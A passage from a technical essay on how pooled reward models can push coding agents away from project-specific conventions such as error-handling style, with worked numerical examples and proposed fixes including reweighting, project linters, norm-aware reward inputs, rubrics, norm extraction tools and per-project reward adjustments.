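Templates have a similar effect. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (Hora, Montandon and Costa, 2026) found that the three most common files in a sample of 10,000 active repositories were ones that GitHub offers to create for new repositories. About 9% contained the instruction file CLAUDE.md, and a similar share contained AGENTS.md. These instruction files could protect local norms if each project writes its own, or spread one style if projects copy them from each other.

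The kinds of projects on GitHub are changing as well. Hora and colleagues found Python files in 29.4% of the sampled repositories that existed in 2016, compared with 39.4% of the full sample in 2026. Tamura and Tsugawa calculated naming distance separately for each language, so a shift between languages cannot explain its fall. But if more new Python projects are, say, small chatbot applications, the names in their code will be more alike whoever writes it.

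People may also imitate the models. A programmer who reads AI-written code every day may start to choose longer names, and then even code written without AI would converge. Xu and colleagues consider this likely, but they cannot tell from their data which code was influenced this way and which code the models wrote.

Finally, reward training is only one of the stages that can narrow a model's output. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a saved copy after each stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. These are the changes, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

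| Training stage | Reasoning version | Direct-answer version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preference pairs | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |

Most of the loss of variety came before reinforcement learning, and it was larger for the version that had imitated answers from only two other models. The reinforcement learning used rewards that a program could check, so the experiment did not test a learned quality score. It also measured variety among answers to the same prompt, not differences between projects. But Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kirk and colleagues that training on human feedback also makes answers to different prompts more alike.

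### Isolating the effect of the reward

Comparing the two agents used to trace lapses in compliance, one trained on tests alone and the other on tests plus the pooled reward, can also show whether the reward makes projects' code more alike. Both should start from the same saved model and train on the same tasks for the same number of steps, with the same KL penalty. Each should be trained several times, because results can differ by chance even when the procedure is identical.

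Both agents then attempt the same tasks in the same projects, none of which appeared in training. Using the same projects removes differences in tools, templates and human habits. The projects should include pairs of copies with opposite norms, as in the test for compliance. They should also include some new projects with no norm, to show each agent's default.

The developer should compare only working code that the agent wrote itself. On HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that less than a tenth of the lost diversity remained when they counted only correct answers. The rest of the loss came from the trained models making fewer mistakes, which is an improvement.

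Suppose the agents raise exceptions at these rates (all invented):

| Agent | In exception projects | In `Err` projects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on tests only | 92% | 12% | 80 points |
| Also trained on the pooled reward: result A | 98% | 38% | 60 points |
| Also trained on the pooled reward: result B | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

In both results, the reward has cut the difference between projects by 20 points, but for different reasons. In result A, the log-odds of using exceptions have risen by about 1.5 in both kinds of project, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts when the reward model cannot distinguish between them. In result B, compliance has fallen in both kinds of project, so the agent seems to have become less responsive to its surroundings without favoring exceptions. A developer who measured compliance only in the `Err` projects would see it fall from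 88% to 62% in result A and to 80% in result B, but could not tell which problem the agent had.

With only two styles, the difference between projects is the sum of their compliance rates minus 100%. The developer also needs a broader measure of distance because most features of style have no norm. The 27 naming features, calculated from an equal number of new functions in each project, would be a reasonable start. If the average distance between projects is lower for the agent trained on the pooled reward, the reward has homogenized the agent's code, even if the agent breaks no norm.

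A third agent would help to show whether the shift toward exceptions comes from the reward model or from earlier training. The developer trains this agent with another pooled reward model, fitted to data in which `Err` projects supply 90% of the comparisons. If the majority in the pool causes the shift, this agent should return `Err` more often, even in projects that raise exceptions. If it still moves toward exceptions, the more likely cause is a default from earlier training that further training has strengthened.

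## Making the reward depend on the project

A developer who finds that a pooled reward model penalizes minority norms can change the model's training data, input or output. In the audit's terms, a fix has to reduce the lean (the part of the preference for exceptions that is the same in every project) and raise the response (how far the reward gap shifts toward each project's own norm).

### Reweighting projects

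The easiest fix is to give comparisons from minority projects more weight in training, which requires only knowing each project's norm. But if the model cannot tell projects apart, the weights only determine which norm it favors in all of them. In the running example, multiplying the weight of `Err` comparisons by nine lowers the reward gap from +1.82 to zero in every project, and any larger weight makes the model favor `Err` even in exception projects.

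Reweighting does more good when the input contains a clue to the project, such as an imported result type:

| Comparisons | Gap with original weights | Gap with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Import present | −0.52 | −2.16 |
| Import absent | +2.58 | +1.35 |

With equal weights, the clue no longer has to outweigh nine-to-one odds, and the gap for `Err` projects with the import is much closer to the correct −2.94. But a fifth of the comparisons from `Err` projects lack the import, and the gap for those still has the wrong sign. The gap is also further from the correct value than before for the few exception projects that have the import.

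Unequal weights make the estimates noisier. If 100 `Err` comparisons count nine times each and 900 others count once, the average is about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted comparisons. The developer also needs separate weights for each norm, because a project in the minority on error handling may follow the majority on naming.

### Leaving style to the project's own tools

A developer can instead keep the reward model from scoring anything that depends on the project, and leave it to the project's own linters and checks. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) takes a similar approach to partial attempts by coding agents. A language model writes the criteria for comparing the attempts. Its instructions rule out separate criteria for formatting, comments or the use of helper functions, and forbid rewarding a behavior just because most attempts share it.

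Deleting the comparisons about error handling may not make the reward neutral between the two styles, because the underlying language model may already be biased toward exceptions. A more reliable method is to add pairs of equivalent functions, one in each style, and mark each version as preferred half the time. The best-fitting difference in reward for such pairs is ln(0.5/0.5), or zero. Training then doesn't push the agent toward either style, so an agent that followed the local style 80% of the time would probably continue to do so.

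To improve on 80%, the developer can add the project's checks to the reward. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes one such reward, which converts the findings of Pylint, a Python linter, into a number from 0 to 1. Pylint's default settings apply the same standard to every project, so the developer should run it with each project's configuration.

Adding checks without removing style from the learned score may not work. Suppose a check subtracts 1 point for breaking a project's norm. If the pooled gap is still +1.82, an exception in an `Err` project still scores 0.82 points higher than returning `Err`.

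The main weakness of this approach is its limited coverage. Of the 1,759 contribution rules that Dang and colleagues extracted, fewer than half were both mandatory and checkable by a program. Linters handle names and formatting well, but a norm such as "return `Err` where failure is routine" requires judgment, so the reward would not encourage the agent to follow it.

### Showing the reward model the norm

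A reward model can score both styles correctly if its input states the project's norm and the model makes use of the statement. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound on the error of such a model. Let Δ be the correct reward gap and Δ̂ the model's gap. If c is the true context and ĉ is the context in the input, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The term |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| is the model's error when the input is right, and |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ| is how much its predicted gap changes when the input is wrong. In an `Err` project, the correct gap is −2.94. Suppose the model predicts −2.50 when the input states that functions return `Err`, an error of 0.44. If the input wrongly states that they raise exceptions, the model might predict +2.50, an error of 5.44. A model that follows its input closely therefore needs accurate statements of the norms.

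To train a model to use context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which the same two chatbot answers appear under two contexts that call for opposite choices. This training raised accuracy to 98.5% when the criterion was stated, but the model still sometimes ignored context. When instructed to rate poor answers higher, it still matched people's ordinary preferences on 52% of pairs from a chatbot comparison site, down from 65% before fine-tuning.

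The equivalent data for code would include the same two versions of `find_user` twice, once with each norm. Ordinary reviews rarely contain such reversals, but a developer can create them by rewriting the surrounding functions, as in the audit. The audit should then use different projects from the training data, to test whether the model has learned to recognize norms in general.

Guessing the context may help little. On the same comparison site, the fine-tuned model agreed with people's choices 77% of the time without context and 78% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the question and the two answers. Agreement rose to 91% when GPT-4 was also told which answer the person had chosen, but the context it wrote may then have revealed the choice.

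Paul and colleagues tested the effect of stated criteria on code. While training Themis, they gave 15% of the comparisons no criterion prompt and 20% a general prompt that listed all five criteria. The rest had a specific prompt for the criterion that the comparison was about. They then tested the 8-billion-parameter model with general and specific prompts, and compared it with a version trained without any:

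| Prompt | Accuracy on all criteria | Accuracy on readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.88% | 82.05% |
| General | 88.16% | 82.52% |
| Specific | 89.78% | 86.06% |

The specific prompt raised accuracy on readability by 3.5 points over the general prompt, which was barely better than no prompt. This suggests that a specific rule, such as "functions in this project return `Err`", would help a reward model more than a general instruction, such as "follow this project's conventions".

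That conclusion rests on an analogy, because readability is not a project norm. The correct answer in each test pair is the file after the commit, and a prompt can help the model find that answer but never has to change which answer is correct. A statement about error handling must do so, because the model has to prefer one version of the same code in one project and the other version in another.

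Checklists are another way to bring a project's norms into the reward. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore a codebase and write weighted criteria for each task. A second model then scored each proposed change by the weighted share of criteria it met. Using these scores to pick the best of 16 attempts by the model Qwen3-Coder solved 54.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.2% for the best alternative method and 39.6% for a random pick. These figures measure whether the code works, not whether it follows the project's norms. When a change passed the tests but scored poorly, a language model judged 46% of the failed criteria to be of little use, for example because they demanded one particular solution.

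Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, told the agent writing each rubric to include only criteria that any correct implementation could meet, and to give tests and changelog entries the lowest of three weights. This suits their purpose of measuring how well a change does what the task asks, but it works against project norms. A criterion such as "Return `Err`" would probably be left out unless the task description mentioned it. For a task whose original solution changed 48 lines, their formula calls for about 12 criteria. If the average weight is 2, a change that omits a required changelog entry loses only 1/24 of the score.

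A developer could give norms the highest weight instead. Typically, each checklist cost 25 cents and scoring each change cost half a cent. All attempts at a task can share one checklist. The scoring model in this setup isn't given the codebase, so a norm that the agent leaves off the checklist has no effect on the score.

### Finding out what the norms are

He and colleagues built RepoNorm, a tool that collects a project's norms before an agent receives any task. For written norms, a program finds contribution guides, configuration files and automated workflows. A language model then extracts possible norms from them, along with each norm's scope, conditions and exceptions. A separate check compares the results with the original text to distinguish requirements from descriptions. For example, a workflow may run a command that contributors are not required to use.

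To find unwritten norms, a language model reads the code and proposes patterns. In Jinja, for example, `first` and `random` both return the undefined value when given an empty list, which suggests that every function that reduces a list to a single value does so. RepoNorm tests such a hypothesis by listing the functions it could apply to and inspecting all of them, or a sample if there are too many. `last`, `min` and `max` fit the pattern, but `sum` and `join` don't. RepoNorm can narrow a hypothesis once and retest it, in this case by limiting it to functions that select an item. It does not treat `min` and `max` as independent evidence, because they share a helper function.

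RepoNorm finally checks both kinds of norm against the current code. If a specific question remains, it searches the project's history, though history alone cannot decide a case. For example, when Jinja's developers moved an asynchronous version of `first` into the same file as the ordinary one, they kept the undefined value, which supports the norm. RepoNorm then accepts each norm, rejects it, or sets it aside for review.

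The researchers gave the accepted norms to the three models in their benchmark of 121 tasks. Average compliance rose for all three, mostly on the work that accompanies a feature:

| Norms | Guidance | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 66% | 64% | 58% |
| All | RepoNorm | 73% | 69% | 63% |
| Tests, documentation, changelogs, style and similar | None | 34% | 32% | 25% |
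| Tests, documentation, changelogs, style and similar | RepoNorm | 49% | 43% | 33% |

Automatically written documentation that described the projects in general changed overall compliance by less than two points, so the explicit list of requirements was probably what helped. RepoNorm took about nine minutes per project version, and agents that used its norms consumed 34% more tokens. DeepSeek produced working code that followed every norm on only ten tasks, up from four, and the other models did so on even fewer.

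A language model judged 86% of a sample of 300 accepted norms to be correct in every detail. Two human reviewers rechecked some of these judgments and mostly agreed. But the accepted norms fully covered only 22% of the 160 norms in the benchmark. When another model reviewed the norms that RepoNorm had set aside and accepted more of them, coverage rose to 53% but precision fell to 75%.

Errors in a list of norms probably do more harm when the list is used for a reward than when it guides an agent. An agent can disregard a false norm that conflicts with the code it sees. A reward model using the same norm would penalize correct code on every attempt, so a developer may prefer a shorter, more accurate list for the reward. Where a norm is missing, the reward model falls back on the surrounding code or the majority's preference. The list also goes out of date as the project changes.

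In March 2026, Li and colleagues described a way to learn norms from a project's history. An agent attempts a task from an earlier commit without seeing the solution, then compares its attempt with the change that the project accepted. It adds what it missed to a document of lessons that it consults on later tasks. After 24 exercises, the agent attempted seven newer tasks from the same internal codebase. In the best of four setups, the overlap between the files it edited and the files in the accepted change rose from 61% to 80%. Its changes also shrank from 2.6 to 1.7 times the length of the accepted ones.

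Code style did not improve. In the one setup with a published breakdown, two language models preferred the style of the agent with lessons in 27% of comparisons and the agent without them in 38%; the rest were ties. Seven tasks are too few to show that the lessons made style worse. The researchers suggest that the lessons mainly help an agent find where to make a change and which internal code to reuse, and that improving style may require another method.

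### Guidance that the reward ignores

RepoNorm and the lessons from earlier commits guide the agent but leave the reward unchanged. If the agent then trains on a pooled reward that doesn't depend on the guidance, it can learn to ignore the guidance.

Suppose that guidance in the input cuts the agent's use of exceptions in `Err` projects from 20% to 2%. The pooled reward still favors exceptions by 1.82, so training makes the agent less likely to follow the guidance. By the formula for the optimal policy, training with the guidance still in the input increases the use of exceptions to 11% at β = 1 and 44% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the agent would almost always use exceptions.

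With a reward model that is given the norm, the gap in these projects is −2.94, and the same training makes exceptions even rarer. A developer who has a reliable list of norms should therefore give it to both the agent and the reward model. If that is not possible, leaving error handling out of the learned score is safer than relying on guidance to counteract that score.

### Predicting a spread of scores

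A developer who does not know the projects' norms can still try to find out where those norms conflict. Disagreement in preference data is often more than noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two sets of chatbot comparisons with several annotators per pair. Annotators' preferences diverged on more than 30% of the pairs, and matters such as length, format or an unclear request influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Standard reward models still predicted a clear winner on these pairs, much as they did where annotators agreed.

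Siththaranjan and colleagues call their remedy distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ converts a standard normal value into a probability. Another version predicts how likely each of several possible scores is. Either way, the spread represents the effect of information missing from the input, such as which project a reviewer belongs to.

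The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores the input explained:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

The r² was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness judgments, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness judgments, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The lower value made the mixture detectable, even though the model wasn't given labels for the two kinds of judgment. For code, a low r² on comparisons about error handling would be a reason to look for conflicting norms there.

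They also used the spread to avoid answers that some people would strongly dislike. With the version that predicts the chance of each score, they ranked answers by the 1st percentile of the predicted scores instead of the mean. This cut the share of jailbreak prompts on which the model preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

The same trick would work badly for norms. Suppose reviewers give a version 1 point if it follows their project's norm and 0 if it breaks it. Exceptions get 0 in 10% of cases and `Err` gets 0 in 90%, so both have a 1st percentile of 0. If reviewers on every project tolerate a version that returns `None` and rate it 0.3, that version would rank first. Caution makes sense when everyone should avoid the same harm, but here it would favor a style that no project uses.

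A large variance also does not show which projects prefer which style. An agent can use it to identify `find_user` as disputed, but not to determine that the current project returns `Err`. The variance does not measure uncertainty from a shortage of data either. A model trained on only 20 comparisons may predict a small variance because none of them include the minority's choices.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the variance. The pooled preference of 86% fits a gap of 1.08 between the means with a combined standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits a gap of 2.16 with a combined standard deviation of 2. They propose collecting two more labels for each answer, which record whether it passes a low and a high threshold of quality. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people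 rate an answer above the low one and 50% above the high one, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. In their experiments, other reward models or language models supplied these labels. For code, such models might bring back the majority bias that the developer is trying to remove.

A single variance also cannot distinguish mild disagreement among all projects from a split between two opposed groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes models that can predict score distributions with several peaks. The models predicted several peaks more often where human raters disagreed more strongly. Two peaks for `find_user` would be a better sign of conflicting norms than one wide peak. The developer would still have to find out which projects belong to each peak.

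### Learning an adjustment for each project

The most ambitious fix is to learn part of the reward separately for each project, much as Cursor is considering for organizations with unusual coding patterns. Training a whole reward model on one project's reviews would need far more data than most projects have. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a cheaper design called LoRe, which was made for individual users. The model learns a small set of scoring directions that all users share, and each user gets a list of weights for them. The chance that user u prefers one answer to another is

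σ(Δᵀ V w_u)

where Δ is the difference between the numerical representations of the two answers, V contains the shared directions, w_u is the user's list of weights, and σ is the logistic function. If the user is a project, one direction might run from exceptions to `Err` and another from short names to long ones. Reviews from all projects help to learn the directions, and a new project needs only its own weights.

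*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a new user's weights from a small set of past choices and estimates how uncertain those weights are. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model to adapt quickly to new users, and in one of its tests each new user supplies 50 comparisons. A small project may not have 50 relevant comparisons in total, let alone 50 about error handling.

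Such an adjustment can also have no effect. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a check on several methods of this kind, including LoRe, in which each user received another user's fitted settings. The quality of the selected texts changed by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The methods may have failed to learn the users' preferences, or the users may not have differed much on that task. A developer can run the same check on code by swapping the weights of an `Err` project and an exception project. If the reward gap on `find_user` does not change sign, the adjustment has not captured the norm.

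When a project has few reviews, the developer has to combine them with the pooled preference. One common method is to treat the pooled preference of 0.86 as if it came from ten comparisons in the project itself, 8.6 for exceptions and 1.4 for `Err`. After n local comparisons that all favor `Err`, the estimated preference for exceptions is 8.6/(10 + n):

| Local comparisons, all for `Err` | Estimated preference for exceptions | Reward gap |
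|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.860 | +1.82 |
| 7 | 0.506 | +0.02 |
| 8 | 0.478 | −0.09 |
| 20 | 0.287 | −0.91 |
| 162 | 0.050 | −2.94 |

After seven unanimous comparisons, the model still scores exceptions slightly higher than `Err`. After the eighth, it scores `Err` higher, but it takes 162 comparisons to reach the correct gap. Many small projects will never have eight recorded disputes about error handling, so the reward would keep penalizing their norm.

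Counting the pooled preference as ten comparisons is a choice. If it counted as only two, two local comparisons would be enough to reverse it, even if both were a reviewer's mistakes.

Knowing how projects differ helps more than changing that number. Each project in the running example prefers exceptions either 95% or 5% of the time, and none prefers them 86% of the time. A comparison that favors `Err` is therefore 19 times as likely in an `Err` project as in an exception project. If a new project has a one-in-ten chance of returning `Err`, one such comparison raises that chance to 68%, and a second raises it to 98%. The estimated preference for exceptions falls to 34% after one comparison and 7% after two.

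This works only if projects fall into two clear groups and the comparisons are independent, but real reviews will be messier. Pitis and colleagues found some evidence that very few choices can be enough to learn from. They used GPT-4 to infer a description of an invented user from that user's choices between chatbot answers, then gave the description to their fine-tuned model. Averaged over five users, accuracy was 53% without a description, 64% with one inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true description. GPT-4 also generated the users' choices, so real people's preferences may be harder to infer.

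A small project usually has more code than reviews. Forty functions that return `Err` are better evidence of its error-handling norm than two review comments. The developer can state that norm in the reward model's input without fitting any weights. A learned adjustment is most useful for preferences that reviewers apply consistently but that nobody can easily put into words.

### Bad habits and one reviewer's taste

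A reward that adapts to each project can also adapt to its mistakes. If a project swallows exceptions in every module, the reward model may learn from its code and reviews to score swallowed exceptions highly. An agent trained on that reward then writes more of them, and the next round of training treats the new code as further evidence of the norm. JUnit's developers had let violations of their own naming rule into the code, and a reward fitted to that code would have reinforced them.

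The questions used in an audit to judge whether a norm is legitimate should therefore also decide which norms enter the reward. Correctness and security belong in a part of the score that no project can adjust. Limiting the size of the adjustment gives further protection. If a project can shift any reward gap by at most 3 points and a serious bug lowers the score by 5, no local preference can make up for the bug. An `Err` project can still turn the pooled gap of +1.82 into −1.18, which is enough to rank its own style first.

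Personal taste is harder to keep out, because one person may write most of the reviews in a small project. Eight comparisons from the same reviewer would reverse the pooled preference in the table above, even though they reflect only one person's opinion. Counting each reviewer once per norm, or capping the number of comparisons from each, reduces this effect. Either method also slows learning in projects with a single maintainer, whose taste may legitimately be the project's norm.

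Reviewers who know that their comments train the reward may also exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people have an incentive to misreport their preferences when a model combines them by Borda count, as ordinary reward training does. A reviewer who wants `Err` everywhere could object to every exception, even those the project's norm allows.

The simplest safeguard is to show maintainers the norms that the reward uses and let them correct the list. RepoNorm includes a web page where maintainers can inspect the evidence for norms set aside for review and accept or reject each norm, although He and colleagues did not test it with maintainers. A sentence such as "functions in this project return `Err`" is much easier to review than the weights in a reward model. If the maintainers decide to switch to exceptions, they can also change the sentence that day, whereas an adjustment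 learned from years of reviews would keep penalizing the new style until enough new reviews had accumulated.
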